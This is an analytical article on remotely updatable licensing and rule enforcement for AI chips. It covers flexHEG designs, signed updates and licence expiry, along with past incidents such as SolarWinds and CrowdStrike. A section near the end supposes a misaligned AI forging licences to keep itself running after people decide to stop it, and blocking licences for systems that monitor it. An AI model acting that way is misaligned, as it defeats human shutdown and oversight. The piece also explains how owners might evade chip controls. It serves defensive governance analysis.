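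Nvidia gave no start date. It also disclosed no enforcement procedure or penalties, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Its obvious sanction is to stop selling to a customer, as it did with Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation over suspected smuggling. Nvidia put Megaspeed on a no-sale list after the company blocked some inspections of shipments, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Nvidia says it has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips. A no-sale list is a serious threat to a company that needs future chips, but it doesn't affect the chips the company already has.

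Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, defended the company's controls before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, but said, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In early October, Nvidia was still calling the known diversion insignificant. Huang blamed a long supply chain, saying the smuggling happens among the customers of Nvidia's customers' customers. A rule that binds only Nvidia's direct customers would miss much of that chain.

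Huang presented Fleet Intelligence in his opening statement as a technology to detect and prevent smuggling, according to Sözcü's *Çip kaçakçılığından evlilik dışı ilişkiye! Nvidia CEO'su 11 saat sorgulandı*. The software only reads data, so it can help detect smuggling but can prevent it only by deterring people or prompting someone else to act. Some lawmakers doubted the company's past efforts. After a closed session with Nvidia's general counsel on 2 December, Mast said the company probably had "controls like a video game chip making company", KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports.

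### Foster's planned licensing bill

Foster has announced a bill for 2027 that would be much stricter than the Chip Security Act. According to Infobae, it would require licences to operate advanced processors, and each processor would have to verify its licence before connecting. A chip without a valid licence would presumably be of little use. The Act's clause on kill switches wouldn't prevent this, because the clause governs only how to read that Act, and a later law could add requirements that the Act leaves out.

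How much power the bill would give the government depends largely on whether the licences expire. If a chip checked its licence only once, when first installed, a thief couldn't use unlicensed chips stolen from a warehouse, but the government couldn't stop a chip that had already passed the check. The Malaysian company could ignore the narrower approval and keep using its chips as before. The government could stop chips already in use only if their licences expired, as they do in Petrie's designs.

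Foster's party takes control of the House in January 2027, which should help his bill get a hearing. Nvidia publicly opposes kill switches and would probably fight the bill.

### Changing the rules without changing the chip

The US government has already used an ordinary regulation to change what some foreign data centres may do with chips they own. Kasanmascheff describes a Commerce Department rule, in force since 19 November 2026, that requires export licences for certain shipments to data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China and some other countries. A data centre may also need a licence to start supplying a Chinese company with significant computing power from chips already on site. According to Martin, the new rules cover Malaysia and Singapore.

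This is close to the hypothetical case in which Washington narrows the company's approval after the sale. The chips do not change, and the company has to read the regulation, check its customers and turn some away. Fleet Intelligence alone would not reveal a breach, because the chips would still be in the right building with the right firmware. TecnoAndroid points out that knowing where an accelerator is doesn't establish who is using it.

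Nvidia says it will apply the new rules worldwide and supports legislation to give them an explicit legal basis. The House has passed such a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, which would let Commerce require licences for remote use of the chips. A chip couldn't enforce the rule as written because it can't detect a customer's nationality. It could enforce a rougher substitute, such as a lower cap on how many chips may work together, but only if it had a secure way to receive the new cap.

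## How does a deployed chip accept a new rule?

The most detailed proposal for chips that can receive new rules is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which grew out of an idea by the researcher David "Davidad" Dalrymple. It is still a design. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, August 2024) describes work on a proof of concept made from off-the-shelf parts and costing under $5,000 a unit, which isn't intended to meet all the security requirements.

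### Inside a flexHEG device

The AI chip and its memory share a sealed enclosure with the guarantee processor. In the most robust version, all data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through an interlock, a component that the guarantee processor can read and control. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests building the interlock into the network card, because data centre companies can already swap that card for another maker's. To enforce a cap on cluster size, the guarantee processor would count the chips in a proposed cluster and withhold the encryption keys if the count exceeded the cap.

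Sensors in the enclosure, such as a conductive mesh in its walls, detect a break-in. The device then erases its secret keys and can destroy the AI chip, for example by discharging capacitors into it. Petrie and colleagues keep this self-destruct circuit separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. A bad rule could therefore stop a chip from working but shouldn't be able to destroy it.

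The rules themselves are software on the guarantee processor, so an operator can replace them without touching the hardware.

### Writing, testing and signing the rule

Suppose the Malaysian company's 10,000 chips are flexHEG devices running ruleset 7, which lets all of them work as one cluster. The new policy forbids "very large training runs", which officials define as runs of 10²⁵ operations or more. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, all 10,000 would reach the limit in 29 days, while a cluster of 500 would need about 19 months. The drafters therefore write ruleset 8, which caps clusters at 500 chips and limits the bandwidth between clusters so that the company can't combine twenty of them.

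Testers try the draft rule on every chip model it covers. They check that it blocks a cluster of 501 chips and doesn't interrupt a permitted job when a failed chip is replaced. A badly written program might count both the failed chip and its replacement, and stop the job. Signatures don't protect against such a mistake, because the faulty file is genuine, as Nvidia's leaked mining driver was.

The company can examine the draft too. The 2024 flexHEG report proposes that owners compile updates themselves from published source code. The company could then compare the hash of its own file with that of the official one. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes. Matching hashes would show that the official file contains no hidden rule, as long as the same code always compiles to exactly the same file.

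The licensing office then signs the hash, which prevents anyone else from forging a ruleset. The design can also require signatures from several parties.

### Delivering a rule the owner doesn't want

The Update Framework (TUF) is an established specification for sending software updates over networks that an attacker may control. API Evangelist, a catalogue of technical standards, calls it the specification "most often reinvented badly", so a licensing office would do well to start from it. TUF divides the signing among four roles:

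- Root keys sign the list of keys that the other roles use. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* explains that a quorum of root keys has to sign.
- Targets keys sign a description of each file, including its hash and size.
- Snapshot keys sign a list of the files that belong to the same release.
- Timestamp keys sign a short-lived notice of which release is the latest.

Uptane, a standard that uses the same roles for vehicle software, separates them so that the theft of one key doesn't necessarily compromise the whole system. The timestamp key is the easiest to steal because it has to sign new notices all the time, probably on a connected server, but a thief who had only that key couldn't approve a new rule.

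The notices expire to prevent what The Update Framework (TUF) calls a freeze attack, in which an attacker keeps showing a device files it has already seen so that it never finds the newer ones. Sigstore considers these regular notices by far the most controversial part of TUF and the threat they address narrow. That is fair for ordinary software, where the owner usually wants the update and only an outsider would hold it back. Here, the Malaysian company itself has a reason to hold back ruleset 8. Aarne and Petrie point out that if updates are voluntary, owners will install only those that give them more freedom, so the rules can never become stricter.

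An expired notice must therefore do more than warn the owner. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a design in which each licence states the lowest ruleset version that a chip may use. If the chip has an older version, or its licence runs out, the guarantee processor stops the chip. This lets the office leave delivery of new rules to the company, as with other expiring licences.

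### What the chip checks

TUF's checks, adapted to ruleset 8, would run roughly as follows:

1. **Signatures.** The chip checks the signatures on the file's description against its list of approved signatories. It ignores a second signature from the same party. This stops forged rules.
2. **Version.** The version number must be higher than the one in the rollback counter. This stops the company from reinstalling an old rule.
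3. **Destination.** The description must name this model of chip and this class of approval. Otherwise the company could load a genuine but looser ruleset meant for chips in the United States.
4. **Size and hash.** The chip stops reading if the file exceeds its stated size, so an endless stream of data can't fill its memory. It then computes the hash, which reveals an altered or incomplete file.
5. **Matching parts.** The program and its settings must come from the same release.

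The last check prevents a program from using settings from a different ruleset. Suppose ruleset 7 sets a cap of 10,000 chips, while the program in ruleset 8 counts servers of eight chips each. If the new program read the old setting, it would allow 10,000 servers, or 80,000 chips. The other checks would miss this because both files would be genuine and undamaged, even though nobody had approved the combination.

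### Changing over while the chips are working

Reuel and colleagues listed updates during operation as an unsolved problem, and *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* explains who must approve an update but not how a busy chip switches to it. Chips could follow the example of many phones and servers, which keep two copies of their firmware so that they still have a working copy if an update is interrupted.

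A flexHEG device could keep running ruleset 7 while it wrote ruleset 8 to a spare area of memory. At a suitable moment, it would start ruleset 8 on trial. If the trial succeeded, the device would advance its rollback counter, and if not, it would return to ruleset 7. The device has to wait for the trial to succeed before advancing the counter, because if ruleset 8 failed to start after the counter had advanced, ruleset 7 would be too old to load and the chip would have no rules it could run.

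The company could exploit this by cutting the power during every trial, so that the chip kept returning to ruleset 7. That would work only until the chip needed a licence that required version 8.

The best time to switch to a new ruleset is when a job is already stopped. Large training jobs regularly save their progress in a file called a checkpoint because hardware failures keep interrupting them. If interruptions were as frequent per chip as in Meta's Llama 3 run, a job on all 10,000 Malaysian chips would stop about every four and a half hours. The company would rarely wait long for a pause, but the ruleset still needs a deadline in case the company avoids pausing.

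The drafters also have to decide what happens to a job that was legal when it began but breaks the new rule. Stopping it without warning would lose the work done since its last checkpoint. If the rule let every existing job finish, the company could start a very large one the day before the rule took effect and run it for months. A short grace period, perhaps an hour to save a checkpoint, would avoid both problems.

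During the changeover, some chips will have ruleset 8 while others still have ruleset 7. Chips could compare versions when they exchange encryption keys and apply the newer rule. A chip with ruleset 8 would then refuse to join a cluster of more than 500 chips, whatever version the others had. If chips with different versions refused to communicate instead, the cluster would be unusable until the last one had updated. Aarne and Petrie propose a similar version check, in which chips refuse to share advanced models with any device that can't attest that its firmware is recent enough. Uptane addresses a related problem in cars, which contain many small computers, with a master list of the software running on all of them.

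The company could still build a large cluster entirely from chips that it had left on ruleset 7. Aarne and Petrie warn of this in an international setting, where a state might delay its own updates until its rivals had installed theirs. A fixed starting date removes most of the advantage. Suppose licences last seven days and the office publishes ruleset 8 on 1 March:

- From 8 March, every new licence requires ruleset 8. The chips install it but keep applying the old cap.
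- By 15 March, every licence that allowed ruleset 7 has expired.
- On 15 March, the new cap takes effect on all the chips at once.

The notice period has a cost, because 10,000 chips could complete almost half of a forbidden run in those two weeks.

After 15 March, the office asks each chip for an attestation. The chip signs a nonce together with its ruleset version, the ruleset's hash and its rollback counter value. The nonce stops the company from replaying an earlier answer, and the counter shows that the chip won't accept ruleset 7 again. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) would require such reports at regular intervals. If 60 chips didn't answer, their old licences would still have expired, so they could keep working only if somebody had defeated the device itself.

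### Changing a number, a program or the signatories

Ruleset 8 could change only one number. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that changes to settings within a fixed range could need fewer signatures than changes to the whole system. The range is important because a program that accepted any cap would accept a cap of one, which would prevent the chips from working together at all.

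A change to the program can introduce a new kind of rule. For example, the office might prefer to limit the operations in a training run directly, so that the company could still use all 10,000 chips for a short scientific simulation. The same report describes a method in which each guarantee processor keeps a list of the chips that have contributed to its data and how many operations each has done. It sends the list with any data it passes on, and the recipient keeps the higher figure for each chip. Keeping separate figures prevents double counting when data travels back and forth. The list would take up about 30 megabytes for a million chips, which is small compared with the data they exchange. However, the new code would control everything the chips sent, and a fault could stop the whole data centre, so it would need far more testing than a new cap.

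The office can also change who may approve later rules by sending the chips a new list of public keys. In the recorded talk *flexHEG*, Davidad wants "a quorum to change the quorum", so that control could begin with one country and later include others without new hardware. In the example, Malaysia could become a joint signatory.

A change of signatories wouldn't affect the company's work immediately, but it would determine who could affect it later. It is also the hardest kind of change to reverse, because if the new list contained a wrong key, the office might be unable to produce the signatures needed to correct it. The chip could guard against this by requiring the new signatories to sign the change too, which would prove they held the matching private keys. A chip that had spent a year in a warehouse would have to process every change of signatories it had missed, in order, since it would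 recognise only the old ones.

### Every three months or every ten minutes

Petrie and colleagues suggest a compulsory update about every three months. Aarne and Petrie would start with an interval of perhaps one month, because the first versions are likely to contain bugs, and lengthen it as the software becomes more reliable. A data centre would need only a few updates a year, which even an isolated site could receive by hand. Officials and owners would also have weeks to read and test each draft.

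Davidad wants operators to update policies much faster, "every 10 minutes maybe", so that they could respond to an AI emergency. That requires a permanent connection into the data centre. He proposes a data diode, a device that physically allows data to flow in but not out, so that the connection can't leak the owner's secrets. A broadcast could reach every chip this way, since they would all receive the same ruleset. A diode wouldn't work for licences issued in response to a nonce, because the chip couldn't send the nonce out.

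Without a nonce, the chip has to use its own clock to check whether a message is recent. flexHEG devices would therefore need a clock that the owner can't alter. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* also considers counting the chip's working cycles, but warns that an owner could save up permission by leaving chips idle.

Rapid updates also require rewritable memory for the rollback counter. A counter that burns one fuse per version would need 20 fuses for five years of quarterly updates, but about 263,000 for five years of updates every ten minutes. Rewritable memory would need protection against an owner who restores an older copy. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites two research systems, TALOS and Keyfort, that have demonstrated this kind of protection.

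Nobody can properly review a new program in ten minutes. An emergency system would be much safer if it could only choose among settings that people had already tested, such as caps of 500, 100 and 20. A new program could then follow at the slower pace.

Davidad doesn't specify what a chip should do if it misses a broadcast. If the chip keeps running, an owner can avoid an emergency rule by unplugging the data diode. If the chip stops, a ten-minute broadcast fault will shut down every data centre that depends on the broadcast.

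### How long should a licence last?

The same choice arises for any licence length T. Suppose expiry times are evenly spread, and each chip holds no spare licences and renews only when its current one runs out. If the office refuses all further licences, the average chip stops after T/2 and the last after T.

Now suppose the office wants the chips to keep working, but its servers fail for a time D, which is shorter than T. Every chip whose licence runs out during the failure stops, so by the end the share of stopped chips is:

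share stopped = D/T

With seven-day licences, a two-day failure stops 2/7 of the chips, or roughly 2,860 of the 10,000 in Malaysia. If the failure lasts at least as long as the licence period, all of them stop.

| Licence length T, also the longest delay before a cut-off | Share stopped by a two-hour failure | Share stopped by a two-day failure | Renewals a day for 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
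| 10 minutes | 100% | 100% | 1,440,000 |
| 1 day | 8% | 100% | 10,000 |
| 7 days | 1.2% | 29% | 1,429 |
| 30 days | 0.3% | 7% | 333 |
| 90 days | 0.1% | 2% | 111 |

These shares understate the damage to large jobs. In a permitted training job on 500 chips, each chip waits for results from the others, so one expired licence can stop them all. With seven-day licences and evenly spread expiries, one of the 500 licences expires about every 20 minutes. It would be better for all the licences in a job to expire together, and for those in different jobs to expire at different times.

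A ruleset with its own expiry date carries a greater risk, because it expires on every chip at the same moment. If the office failed to issue a replacement in time, all the chips using that ruleset would stop or fall back to their baseline ruleset. The office could reduce the risk by publishing each replacement several weeks before the old one expires.

Renewing licences early also protects against server failures. If the chips renewed their seven-day licences every day, each would always have at least six days left, so a two-day failure would stop none of them. But a deliberate cut-off would then take six to seven days to stop each chip, instead of three and a half on average. The chip can't distinguish a broken server from an official's refusal to renew, so every day of protection against failures also delays a cut-off by a day.

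The right interval therefore depends on how quickly the forbidden activity can do harm. The company's chips would need 29 days for a forbidden training run. After a sudden cut-off, seven-day licences would let them complete at most a quarter of a run, while 90-day licences would leave time for three. A seven-day licence renewed daily seems reasonable for this rule. If the chips could do the harm in an hour, licences would have to last less than an hour, and even a brief server failure could stop the company's whole business.

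## How could an outsider misuse the update channel?

An attacker could deliberately cause a licensing failure, or could use the channel to run chips that nobody approved. Defending against one makes the other easier. To keep unapproved users out, the operator guards a few keys closely and sets chips to stop when their authorization is uncertain. A saboteur can then stop approved users' chips just by cutting the chips off from those keys.

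### Stealing the licensing key

Anyone with a copy of the licensing office's private key could sign licences that the chips would accept. The 10,000 chips in Malaysia could run without the office's approval, and so could smuggled chips with the same public key. The forged licences would look valid, so the office might notice only that some owners had stopped asking for new ones.

Petrie recommends keeping the key in a hardware security module (HSM), a device that signs messages without revealing its key. This makes the key very hard to copy, but an intruder who takes over the server connected to the HSM can still request signatures. Firmware licences don't need a nonce, so the intruder could have them signed years ahead. If each chip has 100 spare fuse bits, the 10,000 chips can accept at most a million licences in their lifetimes. At 1,000 signatures a second, the HSM could sign them all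 in about 17 minutes. But in the embedded design, each licence has to match a nonce that a block has already generated, so the intruder can't have licences signed for future nonces.

An office using firmware licences could reduce this danger by having the HSM itself enforce a daily limit on signatures.

A thief could also use the key against approved owners. Because firmware licence IDs must always increase, a forged licence with a very high ID could make a chip reject all later genuine ones. Designers could prevent this by limiting how far the ID may jump.

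Petrie also suggests giving each batch of chips its own licensing key. If a maker sold a million chips in 100 equal batches, one stolen key would unlock 10,000 of them. But this helps only if the office stores the keys separately, because an intruder who reached a hardware security module holding all 100 could use every one. Petrie's other suggestion is to require several regulators to sign each licence, so that a thief would have to break into several organisations.

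### Chips that go on trusting a stolen key

After a theft, the office would want its chips to reject licences signed with the stolen key, but chips with the embedded design can't. Their fixed public key stops an attacker from quietly substituting their own, but it also means each chip will accept the thief's licences for as long as the chip works. A maker could include a spare public key and let a signed message retire the old one. However, an owner using forged licences would block that message, just as they would block a stop command.

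With the firmware design, the maker can release firmware containing a new public key. Honest owners would install it because the office would stop issuing licences under the old key. Owners with forged licences would keep the old firmware, so the repair would be least effective against the people the licences were meant to stop.

A theft from Nvidia in 2022 shows how long devices can keep trusting an old key, even when nobody is resisting the change. Nvidia discovered on 23 February that an attacker had taken employee credentials and proprietary information, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2022). The stolen data included two code-signing certificates, which Windows uses to check who wrote software. Nvidia's *Security Notice* (2022) confirmed that both had expired, one in 2014 and the other in 2018. But Windows accepts expired certificates for drivers, and criminals were signing malware with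 the stolen ones within a day of the leak, according to ThreatDown's *Stolen Nvidia certificates used to sign malware*.

Microsoft had left this gap so that older drivers would keep working. Cisco Talos describes an exception for drivers signed with certificates issued before 29 July 2015. The newer Nvidia certificate became valid two days earlier, on 27 July 2015.

Microsoft stopped trusting this whole class of certificates by default only in April 2026, four years after the theft (Waxman 2026, *Advancing Windows driver security*). Even then, a Windows 11 computer starts blocking drivers signed with them only after 100 hours of use and three restarts without loading one that the new policy would reject. Loading one resets the count, according to Microsoft's *The Windows Driver Policy*. A computer that regularly loaded a malicious old driver might therefore never start blocking it under this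 policy.

An accelerator's secure boot doesn't rely on Windows certificates, so this was not a failure of chip security. But Microsoft was reluctant to disable its customers' hardware, and a licensing office would be as reluctant to disable the chips of honest owners who were slow to install a new key.

### Taking over the firmware

A stolen firmware-signing key would be more useful to an attacker than a stolen licensing key. With the firmware-signing key, the attacker could remove the licence check, substitute another public key, or write firmware that stopped the chips on a chosen date. Petrie notes that an attacker could also get an employee of the chip maker to add a backdoor, a hidden way around the security.

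The embedded blocks don't depend on the firmware, but somebody could tamper with them during design or manufacture. Petrie proposes auditing the final design, then taking apart a sample of finished chips and photographing their circuits. A sample would reveal a change made to every chip, provided the inspectors recognised it, but could easily miss a change made to only a few. If an attacker had altered 100 of the 10,000 chips, a random sample of 50 would miss them all about 60% of the time. That may be acceptable, since 100 unlocked chips are of little use for a very large training run.

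The best-known hostile update reached customers through SolarWinds, a Texas company whose Orion software manages computer networks. The US Government Accountability Office's *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022) describes how Russia's foreign intelligence service got into the company's systems as early as January 2019. From February 2020, the intruders added malicious code to a file that SolarWinds then included in its updates. Customers could download these updates from late March to early June. A security firm found the first evidence in November.

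SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers could have received the code, but that the intruders had compromised fewer than 100. Nine of the victims were federal agencies. In December 2020 the US cybersecurity agency CISA ordered agencies to disconnect or switch off affected versions, then rebuild or upgrade their systems. More than a year later, GAO warned that the intruders might still have undetected access.

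A signature does not protect against this kind of attack, because the maker unknowingly signs and releases the hostile code as its own. An attacker could insert such code into a ruleset before it was signed, and could make the ruleset misbehave only on chips with certain device IDs, so that it passed every test in Washington. Owners who compiled the ruleset themselves would notice any code in the release that was missing from the published source, but they would still have to find any hostile code hidden in the source itself.

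### Fooling the signature check

Signatures also fail if the chip checks them badly. Processors accept small signed patches, called microcode, that change how they carry out instructions. Five Google researchers found a weakness in how AMD processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5 checked these signatures, according to Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026). Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-7033, March 2025* (2025) warned that someone with administrator rights on a machine could load any microcode they liked, so an attacker didn't need AMD's key.

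The flaw is in a check that runs very early, so a complete repair requires a new BIOS (the firmware that starts a computer) from the machine's manufacturer. An Ubuntu operating system update can't fully fix it, and Debian's *CVE-2024-36347* lists it as something Debian's microcode package can't address. Each machine stays vulnerable until its manufacturer supplies the new BIOS and its owner installs it, so there was no single recovery date.

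Needing administrator rights is an obstacle for most attackers, but the owner of an AI chip already has them. If an accelerator had a similar flaw, an owner who wanted to escape the access rule could load their own firmware and refuse to install the fix.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) predicts that, without a major effort, on-chip mechanisms will probably have design flaws that nobody can repair, especially if the mechanisms are complex or change over time. It adds that the effort might include replacing millions of chips. AMD's case suggests that calling such flaws unrepairable is a little too strong, since a new BIOS fixes that one. But the prediction may be about right when an owner refuses to install the fix. The report also suggests putting the verification in separate hardware, which an inspector could presumably replace without replacing the AI chip.

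### Destroying the key

A saboteur could disable chips by destroying the licensing key. If no copy survived, the office could never sign another licence, and every chip that depended on the key would stop when its current licence ran out. With $300 million of chips at stake in Malaysia alone, a ransomware gang might instead lock the office out of its key and demand payment before the licences expired.

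Petrie proposes keeping encrypted backups in several places. These protect well against fire, equipment failure and most attackers, though each backup is another copy a thief could look for. The office also has to keep the password or key that decrypts the backups, and losing it would make them all useless.

The backups also have to work quickly. With seven-day licences renewed daily, the office would have about six days to find out what had happened, restore the key at another site and start signing again. An office that had never rehearsed this would probably struggle to do it in time.

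Under the firmware design, but not the embedded one, the maker could again issue firmware with a new public key, and this time every owner would have a reason to install it.

Petrie recommends using several kinds of block on each chip to protect against flaws and forgeries, but this makes losing a key more likely. Suppose a chip has three kinds of block, each with a separate key. A thief needs all three keys to unlock the chip, but the chip becomes useless if the office loses any one of them. If the yearly chance of losing each key is one in 1,000, the chance of losing at least one is about three in 1,000. Blocks without public-key cryptography add to the problem because the office also has to keep a record of the secrets in each of them.

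### Blocking the channel

Blocking the licences may be the easiest way to stop licensed chips, and it requires no key. An attacker could cut a cable, flood the office's servers with traffic, or break in and shut them down. To limit the disruption, Petrie suggests licences that last for days and emergency delivery by satellite or on physical storage.

Long licences give little protection against an outage of the licensing service if the power also fails, because a restart resets the allowance of every embedded block to zero. Even a one-second power cut that the data centre's batteries didn't cover would then keep the whole site off until the service came back.

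A power cut would be a problem even with the office working normally, because all 100 million blocks in Malaysia would need new licences at once. An office with just enough capacity for this customer's two licences per block per day would take 12 hours to sign them.

A courier could carry the nonces and signatures by hand. The nonces from all the blocks would total about 1.6 gigabytes and the signatures, at a typical 64 bytes each, 6.4 gigabytes, so both would fit on a memory stick. But a power cut while the courier was travelling would make the licences on the stick useless.

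To keep chips running during an outage, designers could allow each one a limited number of emergency starts without a licence, and record each start by burning a fuse. The limit is necessary because if chips could run for an hour without a licence after every start-up, an unapproved owner could restart them every hour and never need one. Twenty starts of one day each would keep the company's chips running through several serious outages, but would give an unapproved owner only 20 days of computing over the life of the chips, less than the 29 days that a forbidden training run would take.

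The firmware design copes better, because a company can restart its chips on stored licences without contacting anyone.

An attack on the satellite company Viasat shows how an intruder can misuse a management network. On 24 February 2022, an intruder entered the management network of Viasat's KA-SAT service through a badly configured remote-access device. According to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), the intruder then sent legitimate management commands to many home modems at once, overwriting data the modems needed to get online. Tens of thousands of modems dropped off the network, many within about 45 minutes. Viasat found no evidence that the intruder had tampered with the firmware or used the normal update process.

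The network was stable again within days, but the modems took longer to recover. Over-the-air updates restored some of them. A factory reset could restore the others, but Viasat considered it quicker to replace them. By 30 March, nearly five weeks after the attack, it had shipped almost 30,000 new modems to distributors. The attack also caused 5,800 Enercon wind turbines in Germany to malfunction, according to The Record. US and EU officials believe the attack was meant to disrupt Ukrainian government and military communications, so the effect on the turbines was probably incidental. An attacker who cut off the Malaysian company's licences might likewise do the most harm to customers they had never heard of.

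Servers with AI chips have their own management systems, which have also had flaws. In January 2024, Nvidia published a bulletin rated critical that listed 11 vulnerabilities in its DGX H100 and A100 servers. Another, rated high, covered the management controller on its BlueField network processors. The ratings describe how serious the flaws could be, so the bulletins aren't evidence that anyone exploited the flaws.

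### How quickly a bad update can spread

A mistake by the security company CrowdStrike shows what a hostile update could do to many machines at once. CrowdStrike's software runs deep inside Windows and regularly receives new files describing the latest attack techniques. On 19 July 2024 one of these files crashed millions of Windows devices around the world, as The Hacker News (2024) reported.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traced the crash to a missing value. In February the company had defined a type of file with 21 fields, but its software supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Earlier files and the 12 automated test cases accepted anything in the 21st field, so the software never looked for the missing value. The July file was the first to require a specific value there, and the software read past the end of its list. A program that checked files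 before release missed the problem because it was also written for 21 values.

CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97% of the affected software was back online by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July, which is within the normal weekly variation.

CrowdStrike describes the file as configuration data, not code. This matters for chip rules because designers have suggested that changes to settings might need fewer signatures than changes to programs, but a new setting can trigger an old fault in a program that has worked for months.

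CrowdStrike now releases such files in stages, starting with test machines and moving to larger groups if nothing goes wrong. The licensing office could do the same with ruleset 8, trying it on 100 chips and then 1,000 before the deadline. That would catch most accidents but might miss sabotage. The malicious code in the SolarWinds updates stayed inactive for about two weeks after installation. In the example, ruleset 8 takes effect only two weeks after publication, so code with the same delay could pass every stage.

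CrowdStrike also lets customers choose when and where to install these files. Under a compulsory rule, an owner could have that choice only until the deadline.

| Incident | What an AI chip channel would share | What would be different |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia certificates, 2022 | Devices may go on trusting a stolen key because rejecting it would disrupt honest users. | Windows trusted drivers from many companies, while a chip would accept only a few signatories. |
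| SolarWinds, 2020 | The maker can unknowingly release hostile code as a genuine update. | The SolarWinds code reported back to the intruders, which it couldn't do from a properly isolated data centre. |
| Viasat, 2022 | An intruder in the operator's network can stop equipment in other countries without a signing key. | The modems obeyed destructive commands. Licensed chips would stop only as their licences ran out. |
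| CrowdStrike, 2024 | A faulty settings file can stop every machine that loads it. | A ruleset with a notice period leaves time for a staged release. |
| AMD microcode, 2025 | A flaw in the signature check lets an attacker load unauthorised code. | AMD's customers wanted the repair, but some chip owners would prefer the flaw. |

### AI systems as attackers

A misaligned AI system might also attack the channel, as early critics of remote disabling warned. Unlike most attackers, it might be running on the chips that the rules control, so it might try to use forged licences to keep itself running after people had decided to stop it. It might also try to block licences for chips running other systems, including any that people were using to monitor it.

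An AI system would be more useful to an attacker for finding weaknesses outside the cryptography, such as firmware mistakes or a badly configured server, because programming skill alone can't get around a sound signature scheme. This search might take a human team months, so automating it would let less capable attackers try it and let capable ones try more targets at once. Defenders can use the same tools, but when they find a flaw, they still have to install the fix on every chip.

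Compromised AI agents could also take the place of the bribed employee. If a chip maker used AI agents to write and review its firmware, one compromised agent could insert a backdoor and another could approve it. The maker should therefore have people check the code that enforces the rules, and should keep its signing keys where no AI agent can use them.

### Does the channel add any risk?

AI chips already accept signed firmware from their makers. Anyone who stole Nvidia's firmware-signing key today could probably write firmware that corrupts calculations or stops the chip from starting. A defender of access rules could argue that the worst attack is already possible, so the rules add little risk.

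The argument holds for that key, because the danger of its theft exists even without an access rule, though a rule makes stealing it more attractive. The argument fails for the other attacks because it leaves out what happens when no message arrives. If Nvidia's servers disappeared, an H100 without a licence check would keep computing. To stop that chip remotely, an attacker has to get something harmful onto it or its server, whereas an attacker can stop a chip that needs an expiring licence just by blocking new licences from reaching it.

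A compulsory update also removes some of the owner's usual defences. When the SolarWinds attack was discovered, agencies could disconnect the affected software while they investigated. If the Malaysian company suspected that ruleset 8 contained hostile code, it could refuse to install it, but its licences would then run out. If it had already installed ruleset 8, the rollback counter would stop it from returning to ruleset 7. It would have to wait for ruleset 9, which might come from the same compromised office.

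Deadlines also bring every owner onto the same version at the same time. Without them, some owners would update late and happen to avoid a bad release. If a million chips each earned $2 an hour and depended on one licensing office, a two-day stoppage would cost their owners $96 million, not counting any losses to their customers.

Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues against such controls more broadly. The company accepts software updates that users know about and agree to, but calls a built-in kill switch a single point of failure and an invitation to hackers. Its main example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government introduced in 1993. The system was designed to give the government access to encrypted messages through stored copies of the keys, and researchers found serious flaws in it.

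The comparison is fair for designs in which the operator keeps a copy of each chip's secrets, but weaker for Petrie's main design, which stores no secrets on the chip and gives the operator no way to read a customer's data. Nvidia also points out that its processors are in medical scanners and air-traffic radar. A rule limited to large data centre accelerators would not affect most of that equipment, though the wind turbines in Germany show how hard it is to know in advance who depends on a system.

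The added risk depends mostly on what a chip does when its permission runs out. A chip that only reports its location keeps working if the reports fail. A chip that falls back to a baseline ruleset can still do smaller jobs, so if someone attacked the channel, the Malaysian company would lose its largest customers' work but keep most of its rentals running. However, thieves and smugglers could do smaller jobs on these chips too. That matters little to the operator if the purpose is to prevent very large training runs, but it removes much of the benefit if the purpose is to make stolen chips worthless.

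## What could the operator itself do with this power?

The attacks described so far required somebody to steal a key, deceive a maker or cut a cable. The licensing office in Washington could harm the Malaysian company without doing any of this, because the chips already accept its signature. They use that signature to check that a rule is genuine, and have no way to check whether the office had a good reason for issuing it.

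Petrie and colleagues, who want makers to develop such chips, concede that anyone who can set the rules gains great power over how the chips are used, at very little expense. The low cost matters as much as the power. A government can already punish a foreign company with sanctions, fines or seizures, but these take staff, legal work and often another government's help. The office could stop 10,000 licensed chips just by no longer signing licences for them.

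### The off switch in the electricity meter

Anderson and Fuloria's *Who controls the off switch?* (2010) examines an earlier case of easy remote control. Britain was planning to replace its 47 million meters with smart meters that energy companies could switch off remotely. The companies wanted the switch mainly for customers who didn't pay. They couldn't just cut these customers off, because European countries treat access to utilities as a human right, but they could move them to prepayment. This often took a court order and a home visit, but a smart meter would let the company do it with one message.

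Light Blue Touchpaper, the Cambridge group's blog, said the companies wanted to avoid "the hassle of getting court orders". But the court process gave the customer a chance to object before anything happened.

Anderson and Fuloria also saw how the switch might acquire new uses. The British government planned to route all meter messages through a central system, which could share out power cuts fairly in a shortage. The same system could black out families in the early evening for missing an energy-saving target. They saw no immediate threat of this but expected the possibility to make people uneasy. They also noted that an operator could cut someone off without an "off" command, by raising the price so high that a prepaying customer's credit ran out almost at once. Similarly, a licensing office could leave every chip switched on but set the cluster cap to one.

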